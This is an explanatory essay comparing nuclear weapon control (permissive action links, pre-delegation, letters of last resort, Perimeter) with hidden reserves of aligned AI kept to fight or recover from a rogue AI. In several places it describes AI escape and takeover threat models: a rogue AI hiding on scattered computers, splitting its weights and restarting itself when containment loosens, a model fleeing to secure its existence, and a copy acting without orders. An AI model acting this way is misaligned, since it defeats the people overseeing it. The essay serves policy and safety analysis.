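# The always/never dilemma for dispersed reserves of human-aligned AI

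## Why anyone would hide reserves of aligned AI, and the dilemma this creates

A dispersed reserve of aligned AI is a set of copies of trustworthy AI systems that people would hide in several places, apart from everyday service, so that some survive if a hostile AI destroys or seizes the others. No government or company appears to have announced one. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, in which states scatter and conceal weapons so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike, and it raises the same problem, which specialists call the always/never dilemma. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to go off otherwise, but steps that serve one of these goals tend to undermine the other.

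Here, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the humans it serves want, including letting them correct it. It is unaligned if it pursues goals that its human overseers would reject. Neither term describes how capable the system is.

### Weights and copies

A hidden reserve of AI would be mostly a file. A modern AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

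AI weights are easier to disperse than nuclear warheads. A state that wants warheads in ten places has to build ten of them, each with its own fissile material, and moving one from a bunker to a submarine leaves the bunker one short. Copying weights leaves the original in place, costs little more than the drive, and produces an identical copy. This makes a hidden reserve of AI easy to imagine, but it also helps thieves. Guards who count their warheads can discover that one is missing, whereas the victim of a weight theft still has every file and may not notice.

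A reserve copy of a model can be dormant or running. A dormant copy is a set of weights in storage, which is easy to hide but slow to bring into use. A running copy is switched on, and it may learn, keep memories or communicate. It can be used quickly but is hard to hide, because its weights have to sit in the memory of specialised chips. Those chips need electricity and cooling, in large amounts if the model is to do much work.

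### The strategy-stealing assumption

The case for a reserve starts from an optimistic argument about competition between humans and unaligned AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might then hope to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. Christiano takes the symmetry argument for this from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. The human side can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, all 100 players should end up with equal shares of influence, 99 of which belong to humans.

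That claim depends on the assumption the post is named after, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that wins it a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. The argument doesn't carry over exactly to the real world. In the comments on Christiano's post, the writer Wei Dai suggested that "assumption" was misleading because the idea seemed more like a research goal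 of making it true that humans can copy whatever an unaligned AI does. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for use in other arguments, and that he would welcome a better name for the goal. Neither reading makes it a forecast, and much of the post lists ways it could fail.

Two of those failures bear on reserves. One is that humans are fragile. They want to stay alive, and may need to if they are to work out what they want and tell their AI systems to do it. An AI that cares only about some unrelated goal doesn't need humans to survive, so it can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Christiano adds that the asymmetry may also run the other way, because machines rely on complex infrastructure, which could be a greater or smaller liability than the human need for food and air.

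The other failure concerns bargaining. Suppose 99% of agents want X and 1% want Y. The Y-agents may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. The X-agents can't use the same threat, because they already hold nearly everything and would be threatening themselves. To match their opponents' share, they would have to be as willing to accept destruction as an opponent with little to lose.

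### From the assumption to a reserve

The case for a hidden reserve is an inference from Christiano's argument, though he does not propose hiding copies of anything. It goes roughly like this. Humans and their aligned systems start well ahead, so an unaligned AI does badly in any contest where both sides can play the same moves. It therefore has reason to look for moves the other side cannot play, or to take away the other side's ability to play at all. That ability depends largely on the aligned AI, since people on their own might not even understand the strategies they would have to copy. If the aligned systems all run in a few known data centres, an attacker able to sabotage the buildings, cut their power or corrupt their software could reduce the 99% to very little before the contest had properly begun. If there are also copies it cannot find, the attacker can no longer count on removing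 the opposition in one blow, and if it suspects that they exist, it has less reason to try. Nuclear strategists call the ability to respond effectively after an attack a second-strike capability.

Humans could also lose their aligned AI by shutting it down themselves. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., whose players included AI researchers and former officials. An AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players responded with an international shutdown that went as far as unplugging the servers. The shutdown took a few months to become fully effective, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre everyone else. The author thinks this was partly because they had also shut down every AI that might have competed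 with the rogue one.

This is slight evidence, because it is one game and the defeat was the players' own judgement about what a superintelligence could do. But it shows how aligned AI could be lost without an enemy attack, and a reserve outside the shutdown would have left the players with some aligned AI. The same post also raises a doubt about reserves. If safety depends on good AI that can fight bad AI, people may have to keep building ever more powerful systems in case a rogue one is hiding somewhere. A reserve copy that nobody updates would fall behind an opponent that keeps improving.

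Other steps in the inference are weaker. The first of Christiano's failures is about the fragility of people, whereas a reserve protects AI systems. Hidden weights help someone with an engineered disease only if the surviving copies can help produce a treatment in time. A reserve weakens an opponent's threat to destroy the world only to the extent that it could prevent the destruction or undo some of it. Christiano's remark about infrastructure also applies to the reserve as much as to the attacker. Weights can't run without chips and power, so an attack on the electricity grid might defeat a reserve even if nobody had found its hiding places.

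No published design for a dispersed reserve of aligned AI seems to exist, though some government or laboratory may have an unpublished one. The closest public writing addresses the subject only indirectly. Christiano offers a motive, and there is an anecdote from the Washington exercise. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat AI, like nuclear weapons, as a national security problem. They warn that it could upset the balance of power between states, and that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. That second warning is an argument for keeping copies few and well guarded. The nuclear literature is far more detailed, but nuclear weapons have no goals of their own. Most claims about how to build a reserve are therefore either borrowed from nuclear practice or deduced from how AI models work,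 and they deserve less confidence than the detail of the nuclear record might suggest.

### Two kinds of error

The always requirement is that a reserve works whenever its rightful controllers order it to. The never requirement is that it never acts without their order, whether because of theft, an accident or its own choice.

The political scientist Peter Feaver has done most to make this the standard description of the nuclear problem. He restates it with the security researcher Kenneth Geers in a later essay on nuclear and cyber weapons, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017). They write that political leaders demanded weapons that would be available even after a surprise attack, but that nobody could use by accident or without authority. Many measures that served one demand put the other at risk. Leaders also demanded much stricter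 civilian control than they exercised over conventional arms, and some of the measures that secured it made the original dilemma worse. The American system developed as a series of compromises among the three demands. The third demand is implicit in the phrase "rightful controllers" in the definitions above.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because the lock, guard or software that controls access to the reserve has to tell genuine orders from false ones by the evidence that comes with them, such as a code, a signature or a familiar voice. If the designers require more evidence, more false orders fail, but so do more genuine ones, especially in the kind of disaster the reserve exists for, when key-holders may be dead and networks down. If they require less, the reserve will still respond in a disaster, but it will also respond to a competent impostor.

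Some measures avoid this trade-off. Storage that does not decay makes the reserve more reliable without helping a thief, and a code that is hard to forge but easy for its owner to use can reduce both kinds of error. The dilemma arises when designers have used up such improvements and have to decide how strict the system's checks should be.

Nuclear planners also distinguish ways of breaking the never requirement. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, follows Feaver in separating accidental use, caused by sloppy handling or faulty design, from unauthorized use, in which military personnel decide to act without approval. An officer may subvert the chain of command for private ends, or a field commander may fire in a crisis because defeat looks certain otherwise. Feaver's account of the United States also covers use by third parties, such as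 thieves.

All of these have counterparts in a reserve of AI. A maintenance fault could start a copy, an employee could start one without permission, and an intruder could steal one. With nuclear weapons, the danger of disobedience comes only from the people around the weapon, but a running copy of a capable AI could itself decide to act, perhaps with good intentions, because it had concluded that its controllers were dead or would have wanted it to.

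### Assertive and delegative control

Feaver described two poles of control over nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, central leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, while under delegative control that ability passes to the people who hold them. Arceneaux stresses that these are the ends of a spectrum and that real systems lie somewhere along it. A quick way to place a system is to ask what happens when the centre stops communicating. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, a paper on nuclear command, control and communications, says that a force under assertive control fails safe, meaning that nobody can fire it without central input, and a force under delegative control fails deadly, because its holders can still fire. Assertive control leans towards "never", often with the help of coded locks called permissive action links, and delegative control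 leans towards "always".

Narang thinks the two poles have also misled people, because every state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, and the interesting question is when. He separates that ability from the authority to use them, a distinction that applies rather uncomfortably to AI. A running copy with a network connection already has the ability to act, and its instructions and values hold it back. Anyone who keeps such copies running in peacetime has, in Narang's terms, delegated in peacetime, whatever the written orders are. A dormant copy leaves the ability with whoever can switch it on.

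There is still pressure towards delegation. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* raises the possibility that humans would lose if they insisted on AI that follows simple, predictable instructions instead of handing the whole war effort to systems that act at superhuman speed. Wei Dai made a related objection to Christiano, arguing that an AI that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes, and unaligned systems will exploit them. Christiano answered that he had in mind broader orders than "start a car company", closer to an instruction to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. Wei Dai suspected that the argument relied on narrow instructions when the topic was safety and on broad ones when the topic was competitiveness. Christiano said that he meant the preferences a user would have on reflection, and he doubted that the ambiguity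 hid an important problem. The designer of a reserve faces the practical version of this dispute, since a copy under narrow orders is easier to hold to "never", but a copy with wide discretion is more likely to be of use when nobody is left to give it detailed orders.

A reserve could be one dormant copy in a guarded vault or twenty running copies in twenty different places. An attacker trying to defeat the "always" side has to reach only one site if the reserve is in the vault, but has to find all twenty if it is dispersed, unless the copies share a flaw that disables them together. A thief trying to defeat the "never" side has to get past the vault's guards, or past the guards of whichever of the twenty sites is least well protected. Dispersal protects the reserve because only one copy has to work, but the reserve is safe only if every copy is. Dispersal therefore also brings risks of theft,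 mistaken activation, and unobserved value drift, in which a running copy's goals move away from what its controllers approved. The vaulted copy is largely free of value drift because stored weights do not learn, but it is the only copy, so a fire in the vault could destroy the whole reserve.

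## What nuclear forces learned about locks, custody and delegated orders

### Custody, and the weapons in Europe

The United States first controlled its nuclear weapons by keeping them away from the armed forces that would use them. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces presidential control to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic attacks take place without his explicit approval. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian agency made the bombs, and only the president could authorise their transfer to the armed forces. Truman at first controlled their use by not transferring them. A written policy then reserved the decision to use them to the president in September 1948.

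Custody served the never requirement well, because an air force could not drop bombs it did not hold. It needed guards and an accurate count, but little technology. However, it made the always requirement harder to meet, because in a surprise attack the military might have no time to collect the bombs, or the enemy might destroy them in the depot.

Distant depots made even less sense in Western Europe, where the United States feared a massive Soviet armoured invasion. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, by the security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004), recounts that the US government thought it politically impossible to keep a large enough army there and relied instead on nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, land mines and anti-aircraft missiles. Many of these had to be kept close to the front, and some were for allied forces to fire. Bellovin has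 never held a security clearance and based his account on declassified papers and the technical publications of Sandia, an American weapons laboratory.

One danger was that an ally might use the weapons without American consent. In a post to a cryptography mailing list, *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) notes that France seemed unstable (its government once exploded a bomb, nominally as a test, to keep it from rebel generals in Algeria) and that the prospect of German access to nuclear weapons alarmed the Soviet Union. The other danger was that Soviet troops might overrun a forward unit early in an invasion and capture its weapons, or that a junior officer who saw them coming might fire without permission.

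### Kennedy's order

President Kennedy responded on 6 June 1962 by signing the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*. It committed the government to buying "permissive links", now called permissive action links or PALs, for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use it. His officials had been working on the problem for some time, and the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes a memorandum from April 1961 on securing the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use.

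The order came with advice from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four possible aims for a link, each harder to achieve than the one before. It could stop a single deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle, or make a weapon useless to a foreign power or organised group that had seized it by force. Wiesner thought existing precautions already partly met the first aim. He did not think anyone could fully achieve the last without developing weapons that destroyed themselves if somebody tried to bypass the link.

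This list is broader than the one in Bellovin's mailing-list post, where he says PALs were meant to deal with physical capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. Wiesner plainly had American troops in mind too, but he was writing about weapons stationed overseas, so Bellovin may still be right about the crews of long-range missiles at home.

Wiesner also addressed the military's main worry, that a lock would fail when they needed the weapon. He judged the hardware simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. The weak point was the code, since a locked weapon would not work if the number never arrived from headquarters. He called this a problem of communication and management, which could be very simple or very complex depending on how high up the chain of command the number was held and how many different numbers there were. If necessary, leaders could release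 the numbers to the American officers guarding the weapons in the field, which would return both readiness and control to their levels before the locks were fitted. A code lock therefore lets leaders move between assertive and delegative control by changing who holds the number, provided that they do so while communications still work.

According to Bellovin, the generals had strongly opposed PALs, partly because they resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted. They accepted the locks when they saw that they could then put weapons near the front without giving the Soviet Union usable bombs if it overran the position. So the lock, a "never" measure, also helped with "always" by making wider dispersal acceptable.

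Installation was slower than the order implied. Wiesner had estimated that the full NATO programme would be finished by August 1964 and cost about $23 million, and the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it precedence over other work. Yet Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no protection in 1974, when the host country's army and air force apparently had a stand-off over them. In 1981 half of the PALs in service were still mechanical combination locks.

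### Why the lock had to go inside

The combination locks were a stopgap for bombs that engineers could not easily refit. Each lock covered a socket, and the bomb would not work until someone opened the lock and inserted an arming plug. Later versions used five numbers so that two people could each hold part of the sequence. Under Wiesner's plan, custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Other bombs and the longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which needed a preset number.

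The first electromechanical switches had four-digit codes, so a person who tried one of the 10,000 possibilities every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Designers lengthened the codes to six and then twelve digits and limited the number of attempts. A thief allowed ten guesses at a six-digit code, for example, has one chance in 100,000 of opening the lock. Bellovin says that the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. This works against the "always" requirement, because a careless or malicious operator can ruin a good weapon by entering wrong codes. The limit also works only because a thief can't duplicate the locked bomb and get a new set of guesses with each copy.

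A long code is little use if a thief can remove the lock or run a wire around it. Bellovin's general lesson for computer security is that a designer should find the one path every use must take and block it there. He suspects that in a bomb this path is the high-voltage supply to the detonators. The permissive action link (PAL) would interrupt that supply from inside a tamper-resistant skin. It would not contain the secret needed to open it, so taking one apart would not reveal how to arm another bomb. Bellovin calls his designs hypotheses and admits that he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work.

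Experts disagree about whether a thief could bypass a modern PAL. Bellovin thinks that early PALs could be bypassed with difficulty, but that the newest type, Category F, appears impossible to bypass. Narang describes modern PALs as difficult but not impossible to bypass, and says specialists have always accepted that PALs only delay use. Since the designs are secret, it would be prudent to assume Narang is right and treat a PAL as a way to gain time to recover or destroy the weapon.

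### The eight zeros

Locks also have to be used, and those on America's Minuteman missiles may not have been. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, claimed that Strategic Air Command set the launch codes to 00000000 because it feared that the real ones would not be available in a war. By his account, this practice lasted until 1977, and crews had to confirm the zeros as part of a checklist. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

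Bellovin objected to Blair's terms, pointing out that a PAL is part of the weapon, whereas the codes Blair described belonged to a "use control system", which governs the launch vehicle. A thief who detached the warhead from the missile would leave the use control system behind. The warhead would still have other safety devices, such as sensors that check for the acceleration, free fall and heat of a real flight, but the thief could presumably fake their inputs, which come from outside the sealed barrier. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) gives some support for treating Minuteman separately from the history of PALs. It was written more than a year after Kennedy's order for NATO, and in it officials put off deciding whether to fit PALs to the missile until they had seen a feasibility report.

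Bellovin didn't dispute the zeros themselves. He wrote that he was not particularly surprised, because the Pentagon was so worried that a malfunction or procedural error would prevent use. His slides from two months later repeat the claim as fact. If the claim is true, the people responsible for "always" quietly cancelled a "never" measure because they thought it threatened "always", and nobody inspecting the hardware would have noticed. The same could happen to any lock whose operators expect punishment for a failed launch and regard preventing theft as someone else's responsibility.

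### Making a damaged weapon fail safe

Codes do not protect against accidents. If an aircraft carrying a bomb crashes and burns, stray electricity in the wreckage could reach the detonators without anyone entering a code. American engineers therefore enclose the parts that fire the weapon in a barrier against electricity, heat and impact. They also place two kinds of component, strong links and weak links, between the outside world and the detonators.

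A strong link is a switch that stays open until it receives a particular pattern of signals, typically a sequence of 24 events of two kinds. A random sequence of that length would match about once in 17 million tries. The pattern isn't secret, and Bellovin classes the device that recognises it as a safety system rather than a security system. The device distinguishes a deliberate human act from signals that a short circuit or burning cable might produce, and it locks up after one wrong event. Designers give each strong link its own pattern so that a single fault cannot open two.

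A weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to fire, and it is designed to fail before the strong link does. One example is a capacitor that stops working above a certain temperature. Engineers put it beside the strong link so that both are exposed to the same heat or impact. If heat damages the strong link, electricity might get through it, but the weak link will already have failed and the weapon will be unable to fire.

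This method weakens "always" because it disables the occasional weapon that might still have worked after an accident. A state with many warheads can easily accept that loss. The method depends on bombs being hard to set off. Detonation needs energy at the right place and time, so a designer can arrange for nearly any damage to prevent it. People, as well as parts, can block a weapon's use. Bellovin says that the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, and that the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The Soviets divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer.

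### Orders given in advance

A force that must wait for a code cannot act if the person who sends it is dead. In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons when there was clearly no time to get a decision from him or his successor. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and told his defence secretary to have the commanders briefed so that they all understood both the letter and the spirit. Feaver and Geers say that between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations up to seven senior commanders held such authority. The record has many gaps, but declassified papers show that pre-delegation went well beyond defensive weapons. One plan, Project Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan to allow a response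 against only one of the two countries and to keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

Feaver and Geers think pre-delegation compares well with the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs from the vice-president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and few of them would be ready to manage a nuclear war even if they survived. Passing command automatically down the military hierarchy could leave several people each believing they were in charge, as communication links failed and came back. Pre-delegated instructions replace the order the president would presumably have given. The president can make them as narrow or as broad as he likes, and they cost almost nothing compared with communications that could survive any attack.

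Pre-delegation and PALs work against each other. If a commander is to act when nobody at the centre is left, he must already have everything a legitimate order requires, including any codes. He could therefore also give an illegitimate order that looks genuine to everyone below him. Pre-delegation thus favours "always" over "never", with the commander's integrity as the safeguard against misuse.

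Good instructions for a disaster nobody has seen are also hard to write. Narrow ones may not fit the event, while loose ones leave a general to decide on nuclear war. Publishing some of the arrangement helps deter an enemy, but publishing too much shows him how to defeat it. Feaver and Geers find the case for delegation strongest for defensive weapons such as nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles, which are useful only for a very short time and would explode mostly over American and Canadian territory. Eisenhower reluctantly agreed to delegate and worried about the reaction of allies whose land was at risk. The United States reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these authorities in 1976. Whether any remain is not publicly known.

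### Submarines and the letters of last resort

The problem is clearest in missile submarines, which survive by staying hidden and out of touch. Extremely low frequency radio can reach a submerged boat, but Bellovin puts its speed at one bit per minute. A twelve-digit code carries about 40 bits, so sending it alone would take roughly 40 minutes.

The United States long accepted that its submarine crews could launch without a code from shore. Narang says that Cold War crews could use their missiles even after losing contact with the national leadership, and that Britain's Trident submarines still carry everything needed for a launch. On the American boats, the captain and the executive officer had to agree that an order was genuine, and several people held the keys. The navy was the last American service to add coded controls, in 1996 or 1997. A launch order now includes the combination to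 a safe that nobody on board can otherwise open.

Britain gives its missile submarine crews instructions as well as the ability to launch. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of every missile submarine. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British government. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office, so the choice between retaliating, holding back and leaving the decision to the commander remains secret.

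The letters give the crew a political decision where there would otherwise be none, and that decision may be not to retaliate. They do not stop the crew from firing, which it could do without them. The crew still has to judge whether the government is gone, from inside a submarine that has lost contact with it. The arrangement weakens "never" to the extent that the crew could misjudge this, or that officers could act without opening the letter.

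### Perimeter

The Soviet Union automated part of that judgement. Its Perimeter system, known in the West as Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. The best-understood part is a command rocket that, while in flight, broadcasts launch orders to missiles whose ordinary links to headquarters have failed.

Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, described the conditions for its use. A senior official first has to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then monitor for the shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detect any, the system checks whether it still has a connection to the General Staff. If the connection works, and between fifteen minutes and an hour pass with no further sign of attack, Perimeter shuts down on the assumption that someone is alive to give orders. If the connection doesn't work, launch authority passes to whoever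 is on duty in a deep bunker.

Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether this last human step existed. In 1992 General Varfolomey Korobushin described a system that would launch all missiles automatically. General Andrian Danilevich said the same year that the leadership had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. In most later accounts, including that of the nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig, a launch still required people in the bunker to act.

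Perimeter was an "always" measure, though Yarynich thought it also served "never". A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed him. That would ease the pressure to launch on what might be a false alarm. The risk is that sensor readings and a severed link to command could mislead a few duty officers who have no one to check with. Feaver and Geers see a similar automatic element in American pre-delegation.

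### India and Pakistan keep the parts separate

India and Pakistan have both stored their weapons in pieces, which is an older and simpler control than any of these. In *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux (2019) uses interviews with Indian and Pakistani officials to explain why the two countries loosen this control at different times.

Until at least the mid-2000s, India's Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, a defence research agency held the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. The two civilian agencies also spread their parts over several sites. No one organisation had a complete weapon, an arrangement that specialists have called a "super-PAL". Dispersing the parts made them harder to steal or destroy, but it made the arsenal slow to prepare. In the late 1980s the government expected preparation to take up to 72 hours. India could accept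 this delay because it planned to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, and because its conventional forces were strong enough that Pakistan was unlikely to overrun it.

Pakistan expects to need its weapons much sooner, against an invading Indian army. Pakistan also separates cores from detonators and warheads from missiles in peacetime, but analysts estimate that the parts are no more than ten kilometres apart, and some think they share a site. Pakistani officials say they can assemble a weapon very quickly. The weapons have locks with twelve-character codes, but Arceneaux finds that technical teams at the bases can probably bypass them. He also thinks that a field commander who has lost contact with his superiors could authorise use. The army may split the arming code between a group commander and a unit commander, so that the second person needed is nearby rather than in the capital.

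Narang describes the result as a sharp change early in a crisis from tight central control to very loose control. Pakistan might then have ten "redlines" instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery of short-range nuclear missiles would have to decide for himself whether the country's existence was at stake. This danger also helps to deter India, because a government that knows the controls will loosen once its troops cross the border has another reason not to send them. Narang contrasts this with China, which has traditionally kept warheads in central storage and has practised fitting them to missiles as if it had already suffered a nuclear attack. China risks being unable to fire at all if its communications fail.

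India's separation of warheads from missiles was already weakening by 2019. Sealed canisters protect a missile's fuel and allow a launch from almost anywhere, but they hold the warhead and missile together. Submarines have no room to keep the two apart. Narang suggests that India may give up the ability to control its submarine weapons as soon as a boat goes to sea. Arceneaux is less worried, because the officials he interviewed insisted that codes and civilian procedures were replacing physical distance. Those officials have an interest in saying so, and a code is a weaker barrier than a missing core, because a thief who steals a locked weapon has all of its parts and can work on the lock for as long as he keeps it.

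### What the measures assume about the weapon

Most of these measures work because a nuclear weapon is a physical object in one place, its owners can count it, it does nothing on its own, and it cannot copy itself. Nuclear planners rarely had to mention these properties because every warhead has had them. The table lists the properties each measure depends on most.

| Measure | Requirement it mainly serves | Property it relies on |
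|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody | Never | Physical and countable: a user must have the object, and a missing one shows up in an inventory |
| PAL inside the weapon | Never; also "always", by making forward dispersal acceptable | Physical and inert: every detonation needs one path that a sealed case can protect, and the weapon cannot open its own lock |
| Limited code attempts | Never | Unable to copy itself: a thief who uses up the attempts has no duplicate to try next |
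| Strong and weak links | Never, against accidents | Physical and inert: firing needs energy in the right place, and damage can prevent it |
| People watching each other | Never | Inert: the weapon cannot deceive or persuade its guards |
| Parts stored separately | Never | Physical and countable: the parts do nothing alone, and joining them takes time |
| Pre-delegation | Always | Countable and inert: a few known people command known weapons, which have no view of the order |
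| Submarines that can launch without a code, and letters of last resort | Always | Inert: the weapon waits for the crew, so the government has to instruct only people |
| Perimeter | Always | Physical: the attack it answers produces shock and radiation that sensors can detect |

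## Deciding what the reserve is for and how ready to keep it

A released copy of an aligned AI could do many things. Its designers have to choose among them early, because the choice determines how capable the copy must be, how fast it must start, and how long it can wait for proof that an order is genuine. The people who locked and dispersed nuclear warheads never had to make this choice, because a warhead has one use.

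The reserve might deter an unaligned AI by helping to threaten what that AI depends on. It might instead fight the AI after it has spread, or restore trusted services afterwards. Researchers have written a fair amount about fighting, less about restoration and very little about deterrence.

### Fighting an AI that has spread

The closest public analysis is Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND. It assumes an AI is spreading around the world and about to cause a catastrophe, and considers only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

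Two of them need no AI. The United States could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the Earth's land. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. People would also lose electricity and communications they needed to keep fighting.

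The other measure is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run the root servers behind the directory that turns web addresses into numbers. If they shut those servers down, copies of the directory on other computers would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and someone would still have to remove it.

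Either measure could also hurt a reserve. An internet shutdown would cut the copies off from their controllers. The pulse's damage to each copy would depend on shielding, the length of any attached cables and whether the device is switched on. An unplugged drive in a metal-clad building should therefore fare better than a running copy.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use AI against AI. One version, "digital vermin", would multiply across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The other, "hunter/killer" AI, would follow the rogue into the machines it had infected and delete it. A hunter/killer would have to break into computers and stay there, match an adaptable opponent, and remain under human control or share human aims. Vermeer assumes the hacking is possible because the rogue would already have done it. He doubts that the other two requirements are compatible.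 A hunter/killer with less independence than the rogue may lose, and the guardrails that keep it under control may slow it down.

Vermeer faces the always/never dilemma again with the vermin. A built-in kill switch would let people clear them out after the crisis, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first, so he treats it as optional.

Despite these doubts, Vermeer argues that the defenders could give a hunter/killer whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal processing power from scattered devices. If capability depends on computing power, this advantage might make up for the guardrails. He considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative.

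The advantage in computing power is much less certain for a hidden reserve. If an attacker has already seized or wrecked the data centres, the surviving aligned copies will be the ones short of chips. A copy stored before the crisis may also lack the hacking skill that Vermeer assumes. A hunter/killer that spreads through other people's computers could copy itself and would be impossible to count, so it would lack two of the properties that made nuclear weapons controllable.

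### Containing it first

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives such tools a later and narrower role. He separates accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from cases in which an AI resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. Against a resisting AI, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks and computing more widely. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, causing catastrophic harm that leaders accept only to prevent something worse.

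Gruetzemacher lists "countermeasure AI" in Class 0, beside closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems, but does not explain what it would be. In a footnote, he assigns Vermeer's AI tools to Class 1 and says they are outside the scope of his paper. The framework therefore gives a reserve less support than the Class 0 entry suggests.

He says responders should first contain the AI by taking away the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power it depends on, and only then eliminate it. He thinks a hunter/killer would be more useful for elimination than for containment, since a shutdown could cut off those resources faster. That suits a reserve, because a copy that joins after containment doesn't have to start up and outpace the AI while it still has those resources.

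Elimination could still be very hard. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI splits its weights among many consumer devices before it is contained and leaves behind a program that monitors the news. When the program detects signs that people are relaxing the containment, it restarts the AI. This is in effect a dispersed reserve of unaligned AI that needs no human authorisation.

### Restoring services afterwards

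The evidence that governments would want something like a restoration reserve comes from four exercises at RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how players acting as senior American officials faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

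Players in all four runs wanted a way to counterattack and backups from which to reset essential systems in finance, food and health care. In one run they said they would also need communications the agents had not compromised. Some players in each run argued that defence against such attacks would require AI, and asked for plans to keep developing it during a crisis. Smith and colleagues do not list a hidden AI among the capabilities players requested, but one would meet several of these needs. A copy stored before the attack could check software for tampering and help engineers rebuild, without anyone having to trust a model that had been connected to the network while the rogue agents were loose.

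Restoration is the least demanding purpose. The copy does not have to outwit anyone, and a delay of a day or two is usually tolerable, so its controllers have time to prove who they are. The designers can therefore make the "never" side strict without giving up much on the "always" side. The political danger is that whoever controls the only trusted AI in a damaged country would be very powerful. Gruetzemacher warns that a recovery that repairs infrastructure but concentrates power would be inadequate.

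### Deterring an AI with something it may not know about

Vermeer leaves deterrence out of his paper. Gruetzemacher treats it briefly, arguing that an AI considering a takeover would have to plan around possible containment measures, and that better preparation makes the outcome harder for it to predict. The threat works only if the AI believes leaders would carry it out. They might not if shutting off the power would starve their own population.

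A reserve could make the threat to switch everything off more believable. Leaders who can restart a trusted AI afterwards lose less by carrying out the threat, so they are more likely to do it.

Whether an AI would respond to the threat depends on what it has to lose. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a model that decides designing its successor is too risky and flees to secure its existence. Such an AI needs to survive to get what it wants, and the post treats kill switches as leverage over it. Gruetzemacher points to a harder case, in which an AI expects people to replace it soon. It may accept poor odds because it will lose everything if it waits.

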